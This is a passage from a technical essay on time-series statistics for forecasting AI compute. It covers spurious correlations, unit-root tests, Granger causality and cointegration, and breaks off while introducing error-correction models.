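*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against getting this by chance were many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear in a much longer record, and he did not accept that a common cause, such as the progress of science, lay behind both.

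To see how such flukes arise, Yule correlated pairs of short artificial series. He made some of his random walks by drawing numbered counters from a bag and keeping a running total. The table is calculated from his results for 600 pairs of each kind, with ten values in each series. At that length, a correlation above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 is significant at the 5 percent level by the usual test.

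| Kind of series | Beyond ±0.6 | Beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 6% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 32% | 3% |
| Running totals of random walks | 78% | 37% |

Yule attributed misleading correlations mainly to running totals of random walks, whose changes are themselves persistent. AI data may have this problem, because a stock of compute is a running total of quarterly additions. If those additions follow a random walk, the stock will behave like the series in the last row of the table. Yule was less concerned about ordinary random walks, whose correlations varied more than the usual formula implied but did not "tend definitely to mislead".

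Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed that the usual significance tests are badly misleading when applied to random walks. They simulated independent random walks of 50 values and regressed one on up to five others, running 100 regressions for each number of explanatory series. A valid test at the 5 percent level would have wrongly indicated a relationship in about 5 percent of cases.

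| Unrelated explanatory series | False positives, levels | Average R-squared, levels | False positives, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

(The R-squared values are adjusted for the number of explanatory series.) A forecaster who tries to explain AI compute with chip sales, construction spending and electricity use together is therefore more likely to find a false relationship than one who uses a single series. When Granger and Newbold used period-to-period changes instead of levels, the false positives almost disappeared. They calculated that, with a single explanatory series in levels, a t-statistic should be called significant only if it reaches about 11.

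### Why a longer sample makes it worse

Peter Phillips supplied the theory in 1986. He proved that the t-statistic from such a regression keeps growing as the sample gets longer, as Ernst, Shepp and Wyner recount in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*. The reason is visible in the formula that links the t-statistic to the correlation r and the number of observations n:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

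With independent observations, r shrinks towards zero as n grows, which offsets the growth of √(n − 2), but with random walks r does not shrink, so t grows without limit. The table shows the t-statistic for a correlation of 0.5, which is not unusual for two unrelated random walks.

| Observations | Correlation needed for 5% significance | t-statistic when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
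| 16 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 18.2 |

This also explains why Yule was less worried than Granger and Newbold. His samples had ten observations, so the threshold for significance was high, and about 30 percent of his random-walk correlations passed it. With 50 observations the threshold is much lower, and about 75 percent pass. With 16 quarters of data the threshold is about 0.5, and the false-positive rate is probably around 40 percent, the share of Yule's correlations beyond that value.

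In 2017, Ernst and his co-authors derived an exact formula for the variance of the correlation between two independent random walks in the limit of long samples. The variance is 0.2405, so the standard deviation is about 0.49, close to the 0.51 Yule found with his bag of counters. In simulations with 10,000 steps, the middle 95 percent of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. For 10,000 independent observations, the range would be about −0.02 to 0.02.

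Other measures of association do not solve the problem. Rank correlations have it too, even though they compare only the order of the values and so limit the effect of extreme ones. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) found that as the walks get longer, the standard deviation approaches 0.47 for Spearman's rank correlation and 0.33 for Kendall's. They also proved that the usual tests of both reject independence almost every time once the walks are long enough. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) got a similar result for distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. Its average was still near 0.5 in random walks of 5,000 steps.

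They also proved that shuffling tests fail on random walks. In a shuffling test, an analyst puts one series in random order many times and checks whether the original correlation is larger than the shuffled ones. Shuffling a random walk destroys the long rises and falls that caused the correlation, so the original correlation nearly always looks exceptional.

### Stationary series can mislead too

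If two unrelated series both return to their averages, their correlation settles towards zero in a long enough sample, as *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes. But *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, by Granger, Hyung and Jeon, found that the usual test can still show false relationships between stationary series with strong persistence, whatever the sample size.

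These findings are compatible, as a formula that Granger and Newbold quote from the statistician Maurice Kendall shows. When both series have the same φ,

variance of r ≈ (1 ÷ n) × (1 + φ²) ÷ (1 − φ²)

The variance shrinks as n grows, but if φ is 0.9 it remains 9.5 times what the usual test assumes. The true standard deviation is therefore about three times the assumed one, and the test will give a significant result about half the time, even in a long sample. In a short sample the correlation is also large. Granger and Newbold calculated an expected R-squared of 0.47 for 20 observations.

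### Rainfall and the price level

The economist David Hendry reported in 1980 that the cumulative total of British rainfall fitted the country's price level very well, and better than the money supply did. Rainfall cannot be negative, so its running total only goes up, and prices also went up throughout the period he studied.

Cumulative rainfall combines the two mechanisms. If each quarter's rain is roughly independent of the last, the total is a random walk with drift. Each quarter adds an average amount, which makes the total rise steadily, plus a shock, which makes it wander. Cumulative chip sales also can only go up, so their close fit with running compute would be weak evidence of a connection if we didn't already know that the compute runs on the chips. Comparing changes is a much better test. In Hendry's example, that means comparing each quarter's rain with that quarter's inflation.

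### A warning sign in the residuals

The residuals of a regression are the gaps between the actual and fitted values. If the regression has captured the relationship, its residuals should look like independent noise. In a spurious regression between random walks, the residuals wander as the series themselves do, staying positive for a long time and then negative.

The Durbin–Watson statistic measures this by comparing each residual with the one before:

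d = sum of (residual − previous residual)² ÷ sum of residual²

A value of d near 2 indicates no correlation between neighbouring residuals, and a value near 0 indicates strong positive correlation. For example, the residuals 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 give d = 0.29. The same numbers in the order 1, 3, −2, −1, 2, −3 give d = 2.3.

When Granger and Newbold regressed one random walk on another, unrelated one, the Durbin-Watson statistic (d), which falls below 2 when successive errors are positively correlated, averaged 0.32. They had seen published equations with an R-squared of 0.997 and a d of 0.53, and argued that a low d shows that an equation is wrong, however good its fit.

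But a Durbin–Watson statistic close to 2 does not rule out a spurious regression. In the example of compute and shoe sales, one trend cancels almost all of the other and the residuals are mostly independent noise, so the statistic would be close to 2 even though the two series are unrelated. An analyst has to look at the trends in the series as well as the residuals.

### Removing a trend or taking differences

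Two simple remedies are to detrend each series, by fitting a straight line to it and keeping the residuals, and to difference it, by taking the change from each quarter to the next. On logged data, the differences are quarterly growth rates. MathWorks' *Time Series Regression IV* explains that the right choice depends on what kind of trend the series has.

If a series varies around a fixed trend, detrending is the right method. Differencing also removes the trend but makes the data noisier, because each change includes the noise from two quarters. In the example, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.10 to 0.14. Successive changes also become negatively correlated, because an unusually high quarter raises one change and lowers the next. The average change depends only on the first and last values, so its standard error as an estimate of the growth rate is about 1.7 times that of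 the slope of a line fitted to all 16 values.

Differencing is right for a random walk, with or without drift, because it leaves only the independent shocks. Detrending a random walk is a serious mistake. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* found that regressing a trendless random walk on time gives an R-squared of about 0.44 at any sample length, so the analyst removes a trend that was never there. The residuals look like a cycle, and Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that this false cycle's main period is 0.83 times the sample length. In 16 quarters of data, that would be a cycle of about 13 quarters, which a forecaster could easily mistake for the gap between chip generations or a wave of building.

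Two detrended random walks will show false cycles of about the same length, and *Pitfalls* confirms that they still correlate spuriously. Phillips and Durlauf (1988) later studied the theory behind these effects in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*. Earlier researchers had mostly explored them by simulation.

A trend that changes slope causes a similar problem. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) lists broken trends among the many kinds of series that produce false relationships. Growth in additions to AI compute slowed sharply after 2023, so a straight line fitted to the whole period would leave a hump in the middle of the residuals. Any other series that surged in 2023 and then slowed would have a similar hump, and the two would correlate even after detrending.

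Differencing is usually a safer first choice than detrending, because unnecessary differencing reduces precision, while wrong detrending can create a false relationship. But differencing doesn't always remove false relationships. Granger and Newbold also simulated random walks with independent noise added, which resemble a wandering quantity that researchers can only estimate. After differencing, the tests still found false relationships in 7 to 13 percent of cases, about twice as often as they should have. Estimates of chip sales contain errors of this kind. Differenced data can also reflect how researchers built the series. For example, the identical quarterly figures for Amazon's Trainium2 chips give changes of zero, whatever Amazon actually did. Differencing also discards useful information when two wandering series stay close together over the long run, which is called cointegration.

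Granger and Newbold suggested building one model in levels and another in changes, then interpreting them together. They cited a study of British consumption that used 16 annual observations from 1947 to 1962, the same number as four years of quarterly data. Spending and the money stock explained 99 percent of the variation in consumption when the model used levels, but none when it used changes, with a corrected R-squared of −0.03.

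A forecaster of AI compute should also compare growth rates. In early 2026, construction spending and compute were both rising, so their levels would have stayed highly correlated, but comparing their growth rates would have shown how far the first construction estimates lagged behind.

### Testing for a unit root

Statistical tests can help an analyst decide between detrending and differencing. David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published the best-known one in 1979. In the version for a series that may have a trend, the analyst runs this regression:

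change in x = constant + b × time + γ × previous x + earlier changes + error

The coefficient γ (gamma) equals φ − 1. It is zero if shocks never fade. If the series returns to its trend line, γ is negative, because a value above the line tends to be followed by a lower one. The test is called "augmented" when it includes the earlier changes to absorb short-term patterns.

The test's null hypothesis, or default assumption, is that the series has a unit root. If this is true, the t-statistic for γ does not follow the usual distribution, so the test needs special thresholds. To reject a unit root at the 5 percent level, the t-statistic must be below about −3.4 in a long sample, or about −3.8 with 16 quarters.

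The KPSS test, which Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin published in 1992, has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series is stationary around a level or a trend. The analyst fits the trend, keeps the residuals and calculates their running total S at each date:

KPSS = sum of S² ÷ (n² × long-run variance of the residuals)

The long-run variance allows for correlation between neighbouring residuals. If the series keeps returning to its trend, positive and negative residuals soon cancel and the running total stays small. If the series wanders away from its trend, long runs of residuals with the same sign make the total large. When the test includes a trend, a result above about 0.146 rejects stationarity around that trend at the 5 percent level.

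Because the null hypotheses are opposite, the two tests work best together.

| Dickey–Fuller | KPSS | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a unit root | Does not reject stationarity | Fixed trend | Detrend |
| Does not reject | Rejects | Unit root | Difference |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | Too little information | Try both and compare |
| Rejects | Rejects | Neither model fits, perhaps because the trend broke | Look for a break or bad data |

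The Dickey–Fuller test can fail to reject a unit root just because the sample is too short. A break in a fixed trend, such as the slowdown after 2023, can also make a series look as if it has a unit root. Running only this test and treating a failure to reject as proof of a unit root is therefore a common mistake.

### Why four years are not enough

A fixed trend and a random walk with drift produce similar data:

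fixed trend: x = a + bt + this quarter's noise

random walk with drift: x = a + bt + the sum of all shocks so far

Both series include the same steady rise. Over 16 quarters, the natural logarithm of a series growing 3.3-fold a year rises by about 4.5. If the quarterly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum by the last quarter has a standard deviation of only about 0.4. On a log-scale chart, either series would look like a slightly uneven straight line.

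The tests are also unreliable on short series. With 16 quarters of the made-up compute series, where each departure from the trend lasts only one quarter, the Dickey–Fuller statistic would typically be about −4. That is barely past the threshold, so the test would miss the fixed trend in many samples. If φ were 0.8, so that about 40 percent of a departure remained after a year, the test would detect the fixed trend barely more than 5 percent of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. The KPSS result depends heavily on how many quarters the analyst uses to estimate the long-run variance. With four years of AI data, most likely neither test would reject its null hypothesis.

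Phillips warns in *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics* that theory gives economists little guidance about where trends come from, but for AI compute, physical reasoning offers some. When a data centre opens four months late, total compute soon returns to where it would have been, as it would with a fixed trend. When an export rule or a lack of money stops a company from building at all, the loss can be permanent, as in a random walk. Compute data probably contain both kinds of shock.

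The choice between a fixed trend and a random walk also affects forecasts. Suppose an analyst knows the growth rate exactly and forecasts two years ahead. With a fixed trend and noise of 0.1, the 95 percent range extends a factor of about 1.2 above and below the central forecast. With a random walk and quarterly shocks of the same size, the factor is about 1.7, because the shocks accumulate over eight quarters.

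## Testing whether one series moves before another

Many analysts test whether an indicator leads by drawing a lagged correlation chart. They correlate the target's value each quarter with the indicator's value in the same quarter, one quarter earlier, two quarters earlier and so on, and plot a bar for each lag. If the tallest bar is at two quarters, they conclude that the indicator leads by two quarters. Using growth rates instead of levels removes the most obvious spurious correlations, but the chart can still mislead when each series' growth rate depends on its own past values.

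### Why unrelated series can show a lead

Analysts often make successive values of a series correlated by measuring growth over a year. Growth rates for the year to June and the year to September share three of their four quarters, so even if growth in each quarter is pure chance, annual growth rates measured one quarter apart have a correlation of 0.75.

Suppose an analyst has 40 quarters of annual growth rates for two unrelated series of this kind. The usual test treats a correlation beyond ±0.31 as significant at the 5 percent level, but at any given lag about 24 percent of correlations will be that large. In a bar chart of the correlations at nine lags, at least one bar will exceed that threshold roughly half the time. Neighbouring bars have a correlation of about 0.91, so the chart tends to show a smooth hump, which looks more convincing than a single tall bar.

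In *2018 and 2019 global electronic supply chain forecasts plus a leading indicator*, Custer used charts to argue that sales at 14 Taiwanese chip factories lead world chip shipments. One chart compares each three-month period with the same period a year earlier. Even if monthly sales growth were purely random, the correlation between one month's value of this measure and the next month's would be about 0.97. The lead is plausible because factories make chips before anyone ships them, but such a chart is weak evidence for it.

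### Prewhitening

Prewhitening removes the part of each series that its own past can predict and then correlates what is left. The name comes from "white noise", a series whose values don't depend on earlier ones. The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised the method in the 1970s.

Suppose growth in construction spending is usually 80 percent as far from its average as it was the quarter before. If growth was 10 points above average last quarter, the model predicts 8 points above average this quarter. If it is actually 13 points above average, the surprise is 5 points. The analyst calculates the surprise for every quarter, applies the same formula to growth in AI compute, and correlates the two sets of surprises at each lag.

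This table shows the expected correlations in a made-up case where compute growth responds to construction growth exactly two quarters later. The rest of compute growth is unrelated to construction but equally persistent.

| Quarters by which construction comes first | Original growth rates | After prewhitening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0 |
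| 4 | 0.38 | 0 |

With 40 quarters of data, all five of the original correlations would typically look significant. Only the one at two quarters reflects a real response, and prewhitening separates it from the other four.

Using one model for both series suits cases where the influence can run only one way. *Temporal correlation between malaria and rainfall in Sri Lanka* used it because rain can affect malaria but malaria can't affect rain. Compute could affect construction, for example if a company that fills its data centres then builds more. Larry Haugh's 1976 version fits a separate model to each series and is better for that situation. It also gives a single test for all the lags together:

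Haugh's statistic = number of observations × sum of the squared correlations

If the series are unrelated, the statistic for nine lags averages about 9, and a value above 16.9 is significant at the 5 percent level.

Prewhitening works only if the models are good. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, a study of methods for brain-scan data, points out that it gives a correlation between surprises rather than between the observed series. The study instead keeps the original series and corrects the standard error. Surprises are often the right thing for a compute forecaster to compare, because the predictable part of construction growth adds little to a forecast. But models fitted to 15 quarterly growth rates would be very uncertain.

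### Granger's test

The economist Clive Granger combined the two steps in one regression. *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) defines one series as "causing" another if adding its past to all other available information makes predictions of the other more accurate. Nobody can include all other information, so the test usually compares predictions from a series' own past with predictions that also use the past of one other series. Economists call a positive result Granger causality.

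Let c be quarterly growth in newly added AI compute and s be growth in construction spending. With two lags, the analyst fits two regressions:

own past: c = a₀ + a₁ × (c one quarter ago) + a₂ × (c two quarters ago) + error

both pasts: the same terms + b₁ × (s one quarter ago) + b₂ × (s two quarters ago) + error

The null hypothesis is that b₁ and b₂ are both zero. The second regression always fits at least as well, because it has more coefficients to adjust, so the question is whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. The F-test compares the sums of squared errors, E₁ for the first regression and E₂ for the second:

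F = ((E₁ − E₂) ÷ p) ÷ (E₂ ÷ (n − 2p − 1))

Here p is the number of lags and n is the number of usable quarters. The last bracket is the number of usable quarters minus the number of estimated coefficients.

Sixteen quarters of compute estimates give 15 growth rates, and two lags leave 13 usable quarters. Suppose that adding construction cuts the squared errors by 40 percent, from 0.20 to 0.12. Then F = (0.08 ÷ 2) ÷ (0.12 ÷ 8) = 2.7, which is below the 5 percent threshold of 4.5, so the analyst can't rule out chance. With 40 usable quarters, the same improvement would give an F of 11.7, above the threshold of about 3.3.

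### How many lags to include

If the regression has too few lags, it can miss a real lead. Construction spending at Abilene came roughly eight months before operation, so a test with one or two quarterly lags might find nothing. But extra lags use up data quickly. With 15 growth rates, adding construction spending would have to cut the squared errors by 31 percent to pass the test with one lag, and by 97 percent with four.

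Analysts often choose which lags to include with a formula such as the Bayesian information criterion, which favours regressions that fit well but penalises each extra coefficient. In a sample this short, it would be better to use engineering evidence to set the lead at about three quarters, and include only construction growth from three quarters ago. This requires estimating one coefficient instead of three or four, but the analyst has to choose the lag before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the best one makes a false positive more likely.

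Dufour, Pelletier and Renault (2001) developed a related method that tests prediction at several horizons. An analyst could use it to test directly whether construction helps to predict compute growth three quarters ahead. The method can also detect indirect leads, such as when construction prompts orders for chips that later become running compute.

### The four possible results

The analyst then swaps the series and tests whether past compute growth helps to predict construction growth.

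| Does construction help predict compute? | Does compute help predict construction? | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Construction is a candidate leading indicator |
| No | Yes | Construction follows compute, perhaps because companies build more after filling their existing sites |
| Yes | Yes | Each helps to predict the other, or something else drives both |
| No | No | There is no lead, both move in the same quarter, or the sample is too small to tell |

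Bellemare's *Which Came First?* describes how the agricultural economists Walter Thurman and Mark Fisher used this design in 1988 to ask whether the chicken or the egg came first. They regressed egg numbers on past egg and chicken numbers, and did the same for chicken numbers, using one to four lags each time.

The interval between observations can hide which series moves first. Granger showed that if one series affects another after one month but the data are recorded every two months, the two can seem to move at the same time. Influence in one direction can also look like influence in both. Cloud companies can start using some chips within weeks of delivery, so quarterly data could show chip deliveries and running compute rising in the same quarter even though deliveries always come first.

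For AI compute, a test run now would most likely find no lead in either direction. That would be weak evidence against a lead, because the test could easily miss a real one with so few quarters of data.

### Data with unit roots

The test also needs movements that a trend can't explain. In an example from Granger, two series rise along perfectly straight lines. Past values of either series predict the other exactly, so the data can't show whether either influences the other. In levels, AI compute and construction spending are close enough to straight lines for this to be a serious problem.

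Using levels also makes the usual threshold for F unreliable if the series have unit roots, meaning that shocks never fade. Toda and Phillips (1993) found in *Vector Autoregressions and Causality* that the correct threshold depends on how many unit roots there are and how the series are linked in the long run, so an analyst without that information can't know in advance which threshold to use. In some cases the threshold also depends on other unknown quantities, which leaves no satisfactory basis for the test.

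Testing growth rates instead of levels avoids the problem if the series have unit roots and no long-run link. But 16 quarters of data are too few to test either condition reliably.

Toda and Yamamoto (1995), in *Statistical inference in vector autoregressions with possibly integrated processes*, found a way to test series in levels without first settling whether they need differencing. The analyst chooses the number of lags in the usual way, then adds an extra lag for each time the series might need differencing, normally just one. The regression includes any extra lags, but the test ignores their coefficients.

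Suppose two lags are enough. The analyst fits three lags of each series and tests only whether b₁ and b₂ are zero. Writing S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the logarithm of construction spending one, two and three quarters ago, the construction terms can be rearranged:

b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ = b₁(S₁ − S₂) + (b₁ + b₂)(S₂ − S₃) + (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)S₃

The first two terms on the right contain only quarterly changes, which are stationary if the series has one unit root. The estimated coefficients used in the test are therefore approximately normally distributed in large samples. Only the last term contains a non-stationary level, and the test does not use its coefficient.

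*Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing* notes that the method reduces precision. With 16 quarters of data, the regression has 13 usable quarters and seven coefficients, which leaves six degrees of freedom instead of the eight in the growth-rate version. The standard threshold is a large-sample approximation. With two lags to test and six degrees of freedom, it would produce a false positive about one time in eight instead of one in twenty, even if the regression were otherwise ideal. The stricter F threshold would reduce this problem but make real leads harder to detect.

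### Prediction without cause

A positive Granger test shows that one series helps to predict another within the sample. It doesn't show that the first causes the second. Columbia University's *Why social sciences are different (1)* gives the example of Christmas card sales, which regularly come before Christmas and so "Granger cause" it, even though people buy cards because they expect Christmas.

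Much of the data on AI infrastructure also reflects expectations. A developer applies for grid power because it expects demand for AI, and a cloud company raises its spending forecast because it expects to install more chips. Such indicators can forecast well without causing anything, as long as the companies are well informed and keep acting on their expectations in the same way. A company knows more about its own plans than outsiders do, so a forecaster can learn about those plans by watching what it does.

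These indicators fail when the expectations are wrong, or when people change their behaviour for some other reason. Filing deadlines for grid requests and Microsoft's accounting change both moved an indicator even though companies had not changed what they intended to build.

These tests also fail as guides to policy, because changing a series that predicts compute may have little effect on compute. For example, making grid applications free would not create data centres. Halting construction would eventually limit compute, but a subsidy that doubled construction during a chip shortage would add little compute, even if construction had been a good predictor until then.

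A positive result can also come from a common cause. Granger called this spurious causality. If decisions to invest in AI affect construction first and compute later, construction will help predict compute even if it has no effect of its own.

Errors in the data can produce the same result. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) found that noise and filtering can create false Granger causality, although small amounts of noise cause only small distortions. Suppose construction and compute always move in the same quarter, but the compute figures contain large errors. Last quarter's construction then helps correct last quarter's compute figure, which improves the forecast of this quarter's compute even though neither series leads. This is a realistic concern for compute estimates based on indirect evidence.

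A Granger test can also miss a real dependence. Running compute depends on chips, but if chip sales grew at a perfectly constant rate, past compute alone would predict future compute as well as past compute and chip sales together, so the test would show no link.

### Tests on data-centre, chip and AI investment data

Nobody seems to have published a Granger test with AI compute as the target. Claims that one series leads another are usually made without a test. In Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026), for instance, the analyst Paul Kedrosky says construction rose more steeply as spending commitments from 2023 and early 2024 turned into building work. This is plausible but describes a single episode.

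The closest published work is *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (Ziółko, Niedziałkowski and Szyma, 2026), a study of whether data-centre electricity use leads Ireland's economy. Ireland publishes metered electricity use for data centres every quarter. Ziółko et al. compared growth in this electricity use with real GDP growth from 2015 to 2024, at lags of up to four quarters in each direction.

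| Which series comes first | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GDP, by four quarters | 0.28 |
| GDP, by three quarters | 0.23 |
| GDP, by two quarters | 0.13 |
| GDP, by one quarter | 0.12 |
| Same quarter | 0.10 |
| Electricity, by one quarter | 0.25 |
| Electricity, by two quarters | −0.09 |
| Electricity, by three quarters | −0.22 |
| Electricity, by four quarters | −0.19 |

None of the nine correlations reaches the 5 percent threshold of about 0.33. Haugh's formula gives roughly 12 for the nine together, below the 16.9 needed for significance, but this is only a rough check because the growth rates were not prewhitened.

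The Granger tests were also inconclusive. The best result for electricity predicting GDP had a p-value of 0.077, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 8 percent of the time. But Ziółko and colleagues tried four lag lengths, and correcting for that raised the p-value to 0.31. The evidence that GDP predicts electricity was weaker, with a best p-value of 0.14 before correction.

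Removing seasonal variation from data-centre electricity use raised its correlation with GDP four quarters earlier from 0.28 to 0.39 and moved the correlations in which electricity came first towards zero. Ziółko and colleagues conclude that electricity use probably moves with the economy or somewhat after it. That fits the physical argument that consumption is not a leading indicator, but the data are too weak to establish it. Of about 120 correlation tests in the study, two were significant at the uncorrected 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about six.

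Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, studied whether the AI stock rally of 2020 to 2025 was a bubble. They used productivity, IT investment and patents to estimate how much of the level of share prices technology could explain, then tested the remainder for bubble-like growth and found none. They considered several checks, including Granger tests, broadly consistent with this result, but another check showed that the relationship between technology and prices had changed over time. The results also concern share prices, which can move long before any data centre opens.

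Some published tests contain internal errors that make them unreliable. *Role of AI Innovation, Clean Energy and Digital Economy towards Net Zero* (2025) used 30 observations and reported that AI innovation predicts American carbon emissions, with a p-value of 0.0027. But the same table lists an F-statistic of 0.47 with a p-value of 0.028 for another pair of series, which is impossible because an F below 1 is never significant at the 5 percent level. The text also describes one rejection of the null hypothesis as showing no causal link, when a rejection indicates that there is one.

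Older work on the chip industry provides a better model for a future test. In *Forecasting the Global Electronics Cycle with Leading Indicators*, Chow and Choy (2006) used Granger tests to check whether expectations, orders, inventories and prices helped predict world chip sales. They then tested the indicators by forecasting sales outside the period used to fit their models. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) had recommended the same two steps in a study of advertising and consumer spending. They used prewhitened correlations to find a suitable model, then judged it by its forecasts of new data.

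## Testing whether two series share a long-run path

Testing growth rates instead of levels avoids many false relationships, but it discards any information in the gap between two levels. That gap is useful when two series are cointegrated, meaning that each has a unit root and so wanders, but some combination of them is stationary. *Co-Integration and Error Correction* (Engle and Granger, 1987) gives short-term and long-term interest rates as an example. Either rate can drift a long way, but economists expect the two to stay fairly close together.

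### Compute per watt as the gap

Compute equals power multiplied by compute per watt, so the gap between log compute and log power is the log of hardware efficiency. Events such as the cancellation of a campus may shift power permanently, and compute will shift with it. Compute and power are cointegrated around a steady upward trend if efficiency keeps returning to that trend, but not if efficiency also shifts permanently.

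The difference matters most in long forecasts, because the shocks to a random walk accumulate. If efficiency is a random walk with quarterly shocks of only 0.05, the 95 percent range for compute in five years runs from about two-thirds of the central forecast to about 1.5 times it, even if the forecaster knows exactly how much power there will be.

There are engineering arguments both for and against efficiency returning to its trend. Efficiency can stay almost flat for months and then jump, as it did when Colossus 2 took the power record. If a jump like this only brings forward an improvement that was coming anyway, efficiency will return to its trend. But chip designers build on earlier designs, so a disappointing generation could permanently set back all later ones, as a shock does in a random walk.

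### Why the test must allow for a trend

The record for compute at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year and the record for power 2.3-fold. A test with a constant but no trend handles this difference badly.

If the analyst simply subtracts one logarithm from the other, the gap rises by about 0.36 a year and never returns to a fixed average. The test will then probably find no cointegration, even if efficiency follows its trend closely.

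If the analyst estimates the coefficient on power instead, the estimate will be about 1.43 (ln 3.3 ÷ ln 2.3), because at that value growth in power accounts for all the growth in compute. This coefficient implies that 10 percent less power goes with 14 percent less compute, but switching off a tenth of identical chips would remove only 10 percent. It also leaves 43 percent of any wandering in power in the residuals, so the test can miss a real connection.

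Adding a time trend to the regression solves both problems. The trend absorbs the growth in efficiency, and the coefficient on power can be close to 1.

### The Engle–Granger procedure

Engle and Granger's method has two steps. The analyst first fits the long-run relationship:

ln(compute) = a + b × time + c × ln(power) + residual

The analyst then applies a Dickey–Fuller test, the unit-root test described earlier, to the residuals:

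change in residual = γ × previous residual + earlier changes + error

The null hypothesis is that γ is zero, meaning the residuals do not tend to return to their mean and the series are not cointegrated. We reject it if the t-statistic is far enough below zero.

The threshold has to be stricter than in an ordinary Dickey–Fuller test because the analyst has estimated the residuals, choosing a, b and c to make them as small as possible. This keeps the residuals artificially close to zero even when the two series are unrelated, so an analyst using the ordinary threshold would find cointegration too often. MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, calculated accurate thresholds by simulating millions of unrelated series. The table gives the 5 percent thresholds for two series, with the small-sample values calculated from MacKinnon's formula.

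| Test | Long sample | 21 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Dickey–Fuller, constant | −2.86 | −3.02 |
| Ordinary Dickey–Fuller, constant and trend | −3.41 | −3.66 |
| Engle–Granger, constant | −3.34 | −3.66 |
| Engle–Granger, constant and trend | −3.78 | −4.29 |

Two series can rise together for decades and still fail a test for cointegration. Engle and Granger found cointegration between consumption and income, but not between American wages and prices from the 1950s to the 1970s.

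But failing the test is weak evidence that two series are unconnected. Engle and Granger simulated cointegrated series of 100 observations in which a tenth of the gap closed each period. The version of the test they recommend detected the connection only 11 percent of the time, rising to 31 percent when a fifth of the gap closed each period.

MacKinnon points out that if the coefficient is already known, it doesn't have to be estimated and the ordinary test applies. For power and compute, the coefficient is 1 by arithmetic, so an analyst can subtract the logarithm of power from the logarithm of compute and test whether the difference returns to a trend. With 21 observations, the test statistic then has to fall below −3.66 instead of −4.29, which makes a shared path easier to detect.

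The compute and power figures must come from separate sources, however, which rules out most of Epoch AI's site estimates.

### What Johansen's test and the bounds test add

The Engle–Granger test gives a different statistic, and sometimes a different conclusion, depending on whether the analyst regresses power on compute or compute on power. The method in Johansen's *Statistical Analysis of Cointegration Vectors* (1987) avoids this choice by modelling all the series together.

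It can also count the long-run relationships among three or more series. Cumulative chip sales, power capacity and running compute could have zero, one or two such relationships. If all three follow a single wandering path, there are two, for example one between chips and compute and another between power and compute.

Johansen's method finds the combination of past levels that best predicts the current changes, then the next best, and so on. Each has a strength λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, which is a squared correlation. For two series and n observations, the test of whether there are any long-run relationships uses:

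trace statistic = −n × (ln(1 − λ₁) + ln(1 − λ₂))

Suppose 40 quarters of data give strengths of 0.5 and 0.05. The statistic is 29.8, above the 5 percent threshold of about 26 for a relationship with a trend, so the analyst concludes that there is at least one relationship. Using only the weaker combination gives 2.1, below its threshold of about 12.5, so there is no evidence of a second relationship. Johansen (1991), in *Determination of Cointegration Rank in the Presence of a Linear Trend*, worked out how trends in the data affect the test.

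Both methods normally require the analyst to establish first that the series have unit roots, which is hard to do with four years of data. Pesaran, Shin and Smith (2001), in *Bounds Testing Approaches to the Analysis of Level Relationships*, developed a test that works whether the explanatory series has a unit root or is stationary. The analyst fits one regression:

change in ln(compute) = constant + trend + p × ln(compute) last quarter + q × ln(power) last quarter + recent changes + error

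An F-test then checks whether p and q are both zero. The correct threshold depends on whether power has a unit root, so Pesaran and colleagues calculated it for both cases. With one explanatory series and a trend, the 5 percent thresholds are 6.56 and 7.30. An F above 7.30 indicates a long-run relationship in either case, and an F below 6.56 gives no evidence of one. An F between the two is inconclusive unless the analyst can find out whether power has a unit root.

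The bounds test assumes that the level of compute does not affect later changes in power, though it allows recent growth in compute to affect them. An AI company that builds more because its existing sites are full could break this assumption. A high F can also mean that compute returns to its own trend whatever happens to power, so the analyst should check q separately.

### Which series closes the gap

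If two series are cointegrated, something must bring them back together after they move apart. An error-correction model shows which one adjusts. It has an equation for each series:

change in ln(compute) = constant + α × last quarter's gap + recent changes in both + error

change in ln(power) = constant + δ × last quarter's gap + recent changes in both + error

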